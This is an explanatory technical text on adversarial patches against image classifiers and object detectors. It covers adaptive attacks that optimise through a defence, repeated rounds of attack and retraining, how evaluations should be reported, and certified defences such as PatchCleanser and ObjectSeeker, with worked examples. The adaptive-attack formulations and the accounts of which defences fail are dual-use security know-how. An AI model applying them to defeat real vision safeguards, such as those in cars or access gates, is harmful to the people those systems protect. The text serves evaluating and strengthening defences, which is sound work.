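Nearly all the attackers in Zheng and colleagues' dataset optimised their patches on a detector without a defence. The main results table therefore describes an attacker who knows the detector but not the defence, although Zheng and colleagues call the dataset a worst case because each attacker had full access to the detector.

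A patch doesn't have to be designed against a defence to defeat it. AdvCloak, an attack from 2020, reduced AP to 4.17 with SAC and to 18.29 with Adyolo, and it produced the lowest AP of the five patch shapes against all nine defences. There is no matching figure without a defence, so these low scores may be partly due to AdvCloak's strength. Still, testing SAC only on T-SEA patches would have given an AP of 48.89.

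The next remedy is to train the defence on more kinds of patch. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard on their new dataset, which raised AP by 15.09 points on average. By their figures, AP rose about 10 points for five attacks represented in the training data and 29 points for two that were left out, where it had started much lower. Under AdvCloak, SAC's AP rose from 4.17 to 71.29, but Adyolo's rose only to 22.36. Extra data can also lower AP. NAPGuard's fell from 52.21 to 43.85 under AdvCloak after training on the volunteers' photographs in APRICOT.

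Kumar and Agarwal also separate patches used to train a defence from unseen ones. Testing on unseen patches is stricter than reusing the training patches, but the unseen patches still come from people who weren't trying to beat the defence.

Calling a patch successful because it evades a defence can also be misleading. Zheng and colleagues included natural-looking patches, such as a picture of a dog, which SAC hardly detected. Under one such patch, AP with SAC was 73.47, almost exactly the same as without a defence. Under the patch of Thys and colleagues, which SAC partly removed, AP was 52.37. An attacker facing SAC would therefore do better with this second patch, even though SAC sometimes detects it.

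### Putting the defence into the optimisation

To build an ordinary hiding patch, an attacker searches for the pattern that minimises the detector's confidence:

δ* = arg min E[ L(f(A(x, δ, t))) ]

As in the toaster patch's objective, A pastes the patch δ into image x under a transformation t, and E averages over images and transformations. Here f is the detector, and L is its confidence that the person is there. An adaptive attacker inserts the defence D between the patched image and the detector:

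δ* = arg min E[ L(f(D(A(x, δ, t)))) ] + α·R(δ)

The first term now rewards only patterns that still work after the defence has processed the image. The optional second term, weighted by α, is a penalty R for whatever the defence looks for. Against LGS, for example, R would penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

This search normally uses gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the result. Some defences contain a step, such as a yes-or-no decision about each region, that gives no useful gradient. An attack may then fail even though an effective patch exists, because the search has no useful gradient to follow. *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023) describes the standard solution, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to get the output but calculates the gradient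 using a smooth approximation of the defence.

For SAC, Zmask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet, Zheng and colleagues repeated the adaptive attacks that the defences' own makers had published. For the rest they designed new ones. They plotted the results as a graph without stating the losses in figures, but their description distinguishes these cases:

- SAC was easy to bypass, and Adyolo and NAPGuard were also vulnerable, because an attacker can calculate gradients through the network that looks for the patch.
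- PAD remained largely unaffected. It relies on a complex segmentation model that gave the attackers no usable gradients, so they could only try to make the patch blend in with its surroundings.
- LGS was easier to bypass with a smoother patch, while Zmask and Jedi held up better. A patch without strong activations or high entropy is also a weaker patch.
- DIFFender was less affected than NutNet because its image generator works partly at random.

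The results for PAD and DIFFender may reflect weak attacks as much as strong defences. An attacker can average over a defence's random choices, as EOT averages over viewpoints, and a better approximation might provide the missing gradients for PAD. A small drop in AP also doesn't make a defence good, since one that falls from 75 to 60 is still better than one that stays at 57.

Tests on other tasks give some idea of how much accuracy defences lose. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* recounts that digital watermarking, an early defence that masks suspicious pixels, had a claimed accuracy of 63% on 400 ImageNet images under untargeted patches. In *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*, digital watermarking's accuracy fell sharply under BPDA, while that of LGS fell by about seven points. In face recognition, *RADAP* (2023) found LGS and image compression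 weak under BPDA, but a classifier with adversarial training did about as well under BPDA as under ordinary attacks, as expected, because it has no separate cleaning step for the attacker to get round.

A failed adaptive attack needs checking too. *DisPatch* (2025) introduces a defence that regenerates the image and looks for regions that change a lot. To test it, the researchers added a penalty to the attack for the difference between the patch and its regenerated version. With α, which balances this penalty against the attack's original objective, set to 0.5, the detector's mAP under two such attacks was above 90% and 84% with the defence. But even without the defence, mAP was about 76%, much higher than under the ordinary patches, so the penalty had weakened the attack itself. Perhaps no pattern can both evade this defence and fool the detector, or perhaps the search didn't find one. A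 tester can get better evidence by trying many values of α and reporting the lowest mAP.

### Five rounds of attack and training

A detector adversarially trained on existing patches may resist them but fail against a new patch optimised on the trained detector. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested this in rounds in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*. They optimised a first-order patch on an ordinary YOLOv10 detector, retrained the detector on images with that patch, optimised a second-order patch on the retrained detector, and so on. During training, each person had a 25% chance of wearing a patch.

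The experiments varied whether each round produced one patch or three, and whether the detector trained on only the latest patches or on all patches so far. The tests used four separate patches per round that no detector had trained on. Plain grey squares served as the control.

The AP here averages over stricter IoU thresholds, so it is lower than the figures above. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary detector scored 0.59 on clean images and 0.52 with grey squares. Retraining with one patch per round lowered AP on clean images by at most 0.01.

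| Training in each round | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Latest patch only | Poor results in nearly every round; AP up to 0.16 below the grey-square score, 0.10 on average |
| Latest three patches | Better against later patches, but each new detector did worse than its predecessor against the previous round's patches |
| All single patches so far | Later detectors benefited, and the loss of earlier robustness disappeared |
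| All sets of three so far | Similar pattern, with higher AP overall |

In the first set-up, AP fell to about 0.36 in the worst case. On average, only half of the people in the test images wore a patch, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than this figure suggests.

Every retrained detector in that set-up resisted first-order patches better than the ordinary one. Later patches had a much larger average effect than first-order ones, so a test that used only first-order patches would have made the defence look more successful than it was. Across the four set-ups, later detectors tended to do better on average across all rounds of patches, but they recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the attack. Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough.

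Robustness carried over to new patches made in the same way if the training set was varied enough. The study doesn't show whether it would carry over to patches made by a different method. Li and colleagues criticise most existing defences for addressing only patches, the simplest kind of physical attack, and not textures that cover a whole garment. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one set of such clothing can defeat several defences.

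The patches also worked on other models when Bayer and colleagues tried them on 21 ordinary YOLO detectors. Later patches tended to be stronger on these detectors too if training had included all earlier patches, though not in every round. When training had used only the latest patches, new ones tended to become weaker on the other detectors after the second round. A patch optimised on a specially trained detector may exploit features that ordinary detectors don't share.

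Each patch took about three and a half hours to optimise, which limited the number of rounds. Nobody knows yet whether repeated rounds of attack and defence eventually reach a stable result. Bayer and colleagues also warn that different optimisation settings could produce stronger patches.

### What a fair report contains

A report on a defence should first state how much the defence lowers performance on clean images for the exact detector in use, because NutNet's average across detectors did not show its loss of more than eight points on YOLOv7. It should then give a separate result for each relevant attacker goal and compare it with the result for the same detector without the defence.

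The defence's false alarms need to be counted separately, because clean AP doesn't change when the defence masks an empty area of wall. Suppose one image in 100,000 contains an adversarial patch, and a defence catches 95% of patches but also reports a patch in 0.1% of clean images. It will raise about 100 false alarms for every patch it catches. That is tolerable if an alarm only blacks out a few pixels, but not if it stops a car.

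*AntiStyler*, a paper presenting a recent defence, lists slow processing and poorer results on clean images as common faults of defences. In Zheng and colleagues' test, PAD takes about 30 seconds per image. A car at 30 mph travels about 400 metres in that time, although the delay might be acceptable for someone searching stored footage. Running times should be measured on the hardware that will run the defence, and should include the time the detector takes.

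A report on an adaptive attack should state what the attacker could see, how the attack handled missing gradients and randomness, and how long the search ran. It should also show how well the adaptive patch works on the undefended detector, and how well ordinary patches and patches built against other defences work on the defended one. If one of those other patches leaves AP at 60 and the adaptive patch leaves it at 75, the defended detector's worst-case AP is at most 60, and the tester needs a better adaptive attack.

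## Guaranteeing a result against every patch of a given size

When an adaptive attack fails, the tester still doesn't know whether the defence works or the search missed a better patch. A certificate settles this for a single image by proving that the model's answer stays correct for every patch within a stated size limit, whatever its pattern or position.

### What the proof has to cover

Nobody can test every patch. With 256 possible levels for each colour value, the number of possible patterns for a 32×32 patch has about 7,400 digits, even before the attacker chooses a position. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, the 2020 paper that presented the first certified defence against patches, Chiang and colleagues define robust accuracy as

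R = E[ min 1{ f(A(x, p, l)) = y } ], with the minimum over all p in P and l in L

P is the set of permitted patterns and L the set of permitted positions. A pastes pattern p into image x at position l, and 1{…} equals 1 if the model f gives the correct label y and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum, an image scores 0 if even one pattern in one position makes the model misclassify it. E is the average over test images.

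For a large network, R is too hard to calculate exactly, so testers use certified accuracy as its lower limit and accuracy under the attacks they tried as its upper limit. Certified accuracy counts only the images for which the tester has proved that the minimum is 1. It can't exceed clean accuracy, because a patch that copies the pixels beneath it is also permitted.

### Intervals and votes

Chiang and colleagues calculated with ranges instead of single values. For a given patch position, each pixel value under the patch can be anything from 0 to 1, and the other pixels keep their values. The tester calculates the lowest and highest values each unit in the network's first layer could take, then uses those ranges to calculate the next layer's, and so on to the output. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is higher than the highest possible score for every other label, no pattern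 in that position can change the answer. The tester repeats this for every other position.

These ranges are often wider than necessary, because the method ignores links between units. If two units equal the same pixel value and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but the calculated range runs from −1 to 1. Chiang and colleagues therefore trained their networks to keep the ranges narrow, which reduced their accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 images in ten classes, their best network for a 5×5 patch had a clean accuracy of 47.8% and a certified accuracy of 30.3%. They considered the method "unlikely to scale to ImageNet."

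Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, used a vote instead. Their classifier sees one narrow band of the image at a time and votes for a label, and the label with the most votes wins. A patch m pixels wide can touch at most m + s − 1 bands of width s. In the worst case, each of these bands switches its vote from the correct label to the runner-up, which costs the correct label two votes of its lead. The answer is therefore safe if

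lead > 2(m + s − 1)

Suppose an image is 100 pixels wide and a band 10 pixels wide starts at each column, wrapping round at the edge. A patch 5 pixels wide touches at most 14 bands. Each of those bands' votes could move from the leading label to the runner-up, so the patch can reduce the lead by at most 28 votes. An image that the classifier labels "dog" by 70 votes to 30 is certified because its lead is 40, but one with 60 votes to 40 is not, because its lead is only 20.

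This method raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 57.6%, with a clean accuracy of 83.8%. On ImageNet, with a 42×42 patch, certified accuracy was 13.9% and clean accuracy was 44.6%, because a narrow strip of a photograph often contains too little information to choose among a thousand labels.

### How PatchCleanser works with three masks

*PatchCleanser* hides a small part of the image instead of showing a small part. It needs a set of masks such that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers all of it. Suppose a photograph of a dog is 100 pixels wide. Three full-height masks, each 40 pixels wide, hide different columns:

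- A hides columns 1 to 40.
- B hides columns 31 to 70.
- C hides columns 61 to 100.

Any patch up to 11 pixels wide fits under at least one of the masks. In general, masks of width m placed s pixels apart cover every patch up to m − s + 1 pixels wide.

Now suppose the attacker puts a patch on columns 80 to 90, which only mask C covers. The table shows the classifier's answer for each pair of masks. Applying a mask twice gives the same image as applying it once.

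| First mask | Second mask A | Second mask B | Second mask C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | cat | dog |
| B | cat | cat | dog |
| C | dog | dog | dog |

In the first round, the defence applies each mask separately and gets "cat", "cat" and "dog". If all three answers had agreed, it would have returned that answer. They differ, so it tests the minority answer by adding each mask in turn to mask C. All the answers in that row are "dog", so it returns "dog", although the majority answer in the first round was "cat". If the answers in the row had differed, it would have rejected the minority answer and, with no other minority answer left to test, returned the majority one.

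The attacker can influence only the four cells that don't involve C. Once C has covered the patch, the attacked image is identical to the clean image with the same masks on it. So the guarantee rests on a condition that the tester can check without running any attack:

f(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for every pair of masks m₀ and m₁

Here ⊙ m means applying mask m to the image. If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, the defence can't return a wrong answer in any of the three ways it can finish:

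- It returns an answer on which the whole first round agrees. One of the masks removed the patch and gave the correct label, so the agreed answer is correct.
- It returns a minority answer after a second round in which all answers agree. One of the second masks removed the patch, so this answer is correct too.
- It returns the majority answer after rejecting every minority one. If the majority were wrong, the correct answer would be in the minority. The first mask that produced it by removing the patch would then have passed the second round, and the defence would already have returned the correct answer.

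With only three masks, A and C together leave just 20 columns visible, and few photographs would pass the test. The default for ImageNet is a grid of 36 masks. For a 32×32 patch in a 224×224 image, each mask is 64×64 pixels, so two masks hide at most 16% of the image. The tester has to check 666 pairs for each image, counting each mask paired with itself.

### Accuracy and cost on ImageNet

The table gives results for a square patch that covers 2% of the image and can be anywhere in it. *PatchCleanser* used a vision transformer and measured its speed on a sample of 5,000 images with one Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics card. The accuracy figures in the last row come from the same sample. PatchGuard and BagCert are earlier defences that combine evidence from small regions of the image.

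| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi | 44.4% | 14.0% | 4,740 ms |
| BagCert | 45.3% | 22.7% | 14 ms |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 44 ms |
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 83.9% | 62.1% | 672 ms |
| PatchCleanser, set for speed | 82.7% | 44.3% | 79 ms |

Without any defence, the same transformer had a clean accuracy of 84.8%, so the defence lowers clean accuracy by less than one point. The images without a certificate make up 37.9% of the total. This includes 16.1% that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack. It classifies the other 21.8% correctly when they are clean, but fails under at least one pair of masks. Some of that 21.8% may be safe in practice, because a failed pair doesn't prove that an attack exists.

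A car at 30 mph travels 9 metres in 672 milliseconds. An attacker who wants delay can lengthen this time by causing disagreement in the first round, which forces the defence to run many second rounds. In the worst case, it classifies 1,296 masked images instead of 36. *PatchCleanser* includes a variant whose worst-case computation grows only in proportion to the number of masks, with slightly lower clean accuracy.

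The 62.1% figure dates from 2022 and may no longer be the record, but PatchCleanser remains a standard point of comparison. *CertMask* (2025) calls it the state of the art and compares its own method with it on ImageNet, using patches of 1%, 2% and 3%.

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied the original method to traffic signs. With a 2.4% patch, certified accuracy was only 1.7% for one network and 4.8% for another, because networks with ordinary training misclassified the masked signs. Training with masks raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, and lowered clean accuracy with the defence by 0.6 and 2.4 points. These results come from 2,000 test images and one training run per setting. High certified accuracy on ImageNet is therefore no reason to expect it on another task, unless the classifier has learned to classify masked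 images from that task.

### One patch of one size

The proof in the dog example fails if the patch is even one pixel too wide. Masks A and B each cover only part of a 12-pixel patch on columns 30 to 41, and C covers none of it. The attacker can therefore influence the answer under each mask. If all three answers are "cat", the defence returns "cat" without a second round.

Two small patches can have the same effect. If one covers columns 10 to 14 and the other columns 80 to 84, mask A removes the first and mask C the second, but no single mask removes both. The certificate doesn't apply to either of these attacks, but that doesn't mean they will succeed.

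The guarantee does cover smaller patches and any shape that fits inside the certified square. A long, thin strip with the same area may not fit. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, *PatchCleanser* used larger sets of masks to cover more kinds of attack, with these results:

| What the attacker may use | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the image | 68.2% |
| Any one rectangle, up to 1% | 49.8% |
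| One square, 2% | 63.2% |
| Two squares, 1% each | 45.8% |

The last two attackers control the same number of pixels, but splitting them between two squares lowers the defender's score by more than 17 points, partly because the classifier now has to be right under every combination of four masks.

Some defences are even more sensitive to the size they expect. According to *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021), PatchGuard loses all its guarantees if the patch is even slightly larger than the size it was set for. A cautious operator can prepare for a larger patch. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is 46.1% for a 64×64 patch, a guarantee that also covers a 32×32 patch, but it falls to 20.5% for a 112×112 patch, which is a quarter of the image.

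The budget is a share of the image, so a sticker of fixed physical size can exceed it as the camera approaches. A sticker that fills 2% of the image from 10 metres away fills about 8% from 5 metres. A certificate for 2% would then no longer apply, unless the software first crops the image to the object. The tester should therefore choose the budget from the shortest distance at which the system must still be correct.

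### Right answers and alarms

Some certified defences guarantee only that an attack will be detected. This is easier to prove because the simplest such defence needs only PatchCleanser's first round. If all the masked answers agree, the answer is correct, and if they disagree, the defence raises an alarm and gives no answer. The classifier then has to be right under each of 36 single masks, rather than all 666 pairs.

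Minority Reports, an earlier defence that also uses masks, works on this principle. In a test reported in *PatchCleanser*, with a 2% patch on ImageNet, its certified accuracy reached 74.3%, higher than PatchCleanser's, but only with lower clean accuracy. When clean accuracy was about 84%, both defences had a certified accuracy of around 60%.

These percentages measure different guarantees. For Minority Reports, 74.3% is the share of images on which no permitted patch can cause an unnoticed wrong answer. It doesn't guarantee any correct answers under attack, because an attacker can make the defence raise an alarm every time. Forcing an alarm is of little use to an attacker who wants a face-recognition gate to open, but it is enough for one who wants to keep the gate closed to everyone. An alarm delays a refused visitor by only a few seconds if a guard can check them, but it may force a driverless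 car to stop.

Alarms also happen without an attack. DetectorGuard, an earlier certified defence for object detectors, raised false alarms on 1.4% to 5.2% of clean images, depending on the detector and dataset. At 20 images per second, a rate of 5.2% averages about one false alarm per second, although in real video they would probably come in clusters. A defence that refused every image would never give a wrong answer, so reports on these defences should give the shares of right answers, wrong answers and refusals, both with and without an attack.

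### Any wrong label and one chosen label

A guarantee against untargeted attacks also covers every targeted attack within the same budget. If a proof shows that a classifier will label an image "dog" under every permitted patch, it also shows that no permitted patch can change the label to "toaster". A guarantee against one targeted attack doesn't cover untargeted attacks, because a patch that can't produce "toaster" may still produce another wrong label.

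| Labels that a patch can produce | Images | Safe from any wrong label | Safe from "toaster" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the correct one | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Some wrong ones, but not "toaster" | 30 | No | Yes |
| "Toaster" and perhaps others | 10 | No | No |

The model is safe from attacks that target the label "toaster" on 90% of images, but from untargeted attacks on only 60%. A developer could raise the first figure to 100% by deleting "toaster" from the list of labels, but this would not protect against other mistakes. The targeted guarantee may still be the relevant one for a gate that opens only for one person's label, and it may be available for images that cannot be certified against every error.

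A guarantee that the correct label stays among a model's top k answers is weaker in a different way, because when k is more than 1, the attacker's label may still rank first. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) presents a method that can prove this guarantee. In tests with a patch size of 96, it still certified 29.9% to 57.3% of images, but these figures aren't comparable with PatchCleanser's because the guarantee is weaker.

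### Objects that a patch can't hide

A detector has to find several objects in one image, and a mask that removes the patch may also cover one of them. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) therefore collects boxes from many masked versions of the image without requiring the results to agree. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and, for each line, runs an ordinary detector twice, blanking out one side and then the other. This takes 120 runs, plus one on the whole image. Some of these runs will normally remove the patch and leave most of a given object visible. Unlike PatchCleanser, the defence can run without knowing the patch's size or shape, although the tester has to state them to calculate a guarantee.

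The many runs produce duplicate boxes. The defence deletes a box found in a masked image if more than 60% of that box lies inside a box with the same label found in the whole image. It then merges similar boxes among those left. An attacker might create a false box that makes the defence delete a correct one. The proof allows for this by calculating how much of the object the false box would have to cover to cause the deletion.

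Suppose an object fills 10,000 pixels, and a correct box from a masked image contains 5,000 of them plus 1,000 pixels of background. Any box that causes the correct box to be deleted must cover more than 3,600 of its 6,000 pixels. At most 1,000 of these can be background, so more than 2,600 must belong to the object, and a box still covers at least 26% of the object. If the correct box had contained 4,000 pixels of background and 2,000 of the object, the attacker's box could have missed the object entirely, and there would be no guarantee.

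Xiang and colleagues measure this coverage as intersection over area:

IoA(b, d) = area of (b ∩ d) / area of b

Here b is the object's true box and d is a box in the output with the correct label. The object counts as detected if IoA exceeds a threshold T, which is zero in the main results, so any overlap is enough. This rule resembles the zero-overlap rule that Cao and colleagues used for hidden pedestrians, but it also requires the correct label.

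Certified recall is the share of labelled objects for which the proof holds against every patch in the budget. The table gives it for a square patch covering 1% of the image on VOC, a standard set of photographs with 20 object classes. Xiang and colleagues set each confidence threshold so that the detector found 80% of the objects in clean images.

| Detector and defence | Patch far from the object | Patch close to it | Patch on it |
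|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOR with DetectorGuard | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| YOLOR with ObjectSeeker | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| Swin with DetectorGuard | 31.2% | 23.0% | 10.4% |
| Swin with ObjectSeeker | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |

The last column applies to a person who wears a patch and to an attacker who may choose any position. About four in five objects in that column have no guarantee. Some could never have one, because the patch can completely cover objects smaller than itself, which make up 9.7% of the objects in VOC and 47.2% in COCO.

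The choice of overlap measure can change which detector looks better. Xiang and colleagues also tested a version of the defence that guarantees an IoU above 0.5, but only when the patch is far from the object. Under this stricter rule, YOLOR's certified recall on VOC was 48.3% and Swin's was 34.9%, although Swin leads when any overlap counts. The looser guarantee could be enough for a car that only needs to know that something is ahead, but not for a robot that has to pick the object up.

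Neither guarantee covers appearing attacks. Certified recall measures whether each real object has a box, so extra boxes can't lower it. ObjectSeeker also keeps every box from the whole image, including any the patch created. A rule that kept only boxes found in every masked image would remove many false ones, but it would also delete most real objects, since each lies in an area that some mask blanks out.

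Measuring coverage by area also leaves a loophole, because a box around the whole image has an IoA of 1 with every object. Xiang and colleagues point out that an alarm-only defence could respond to a suspected attack by drawing such a box for every class, and would then count as always giving a robust prediction. Its certified recall would be unchanged, but its output would be useless for locating objects. They rely on ordinary AP to rule out large boxes on clean images. On VOC with YOLOR, ObjectSeeker lowered AP only from 94.3% to 92.9%.

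### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The attacker in these proofs can choose a new pattern and position for every image and set each pixel exactly, whereas a real sticker has one pattern, printed in imperfect colours and seen in changing light. Xiang and colleagues concede that their certificates are "over-conservative" for physical attacks. The method of proof makes them more conservative still, because an image loses its certificate if one pair of masks hides the dog's head, even if no patch could fool the defence. Certified accuracy therefore poorly predicts how many images a typical printed patch would cause the model to misclassify.

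Tested accuracy, by contrast, overestimates robustness, sometimes by a wide margin. LGS, the defence that smooths out abrupt changes between pixels, kept 78% accuracy on ImageNet against a 42×42 patch when Chiang and colleagues used an ordinary attack. When they included the smoothing in the attack's calculations, accuracy fell to 14%, although the patch was the same size and could only be in a corner.

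Where both figures exist, the gap between them shows how much remains unknown. The first row below averages results for three networks on CIFAR-10 with a 5×5 patch, and its tested figure comes from 400 images. The other two rows are for the first of the two traffic-sign networks.

| Defence | Certified accuracy | Tested accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with intervals | 24.9% | 29.1% | 4.2 points |
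| PatchCleanser, ordinary training | 1.7% | 72.8% | 71.1 points |
| PatchCleanser, training with masks | 53.5% | 80.9% | 27.4 points |

In the first row, the true robust accuracy must be close to 27%, so the worst-case figure is hardly pessimistic. In the second row, the true accuracy could be almost anything. The patches in the traffic-sign tests targeted the undefended network, so an adaptive attack might well lower the 72.8% figure. Training with masks improved the tested figure by 8 points and the certified one by 52. Most of the benefit was therefore in the accuracy that could be proved, and it's unclear how much harder the training would make a real attack.

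The objection is strongest when the certified figure is low, because a low figure may be due to a weak proof or a weak defence. It doesn't make a high tested figure more trustworthy. A buyer comparing two defences can still rely on certified accuracy if one defence's certified figure exceeds the other's tested figure for the same images and budget, because the first must then be more robust. If the defences' ranges from certified to tested accuracy overlap, comparing them requires stronger attacks or better proofs.

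The value of a partial guarantee also depends on how many images the attacker needs the system to misclassify. Suppose a system has certificates for 62% of images, and an attacker appears in ten of them. If the images were independent, the chance that all ten had a certificate would be below 1%, so an attacker who needs only one wrong label would probably find an image without a certificate. An attacker who has to succeed in every image would almost certainly fail, because the chance that at least one of the ten had a certificate would be over 99.9%. Successive video frames are not independent, so both figures are too extreme for them.
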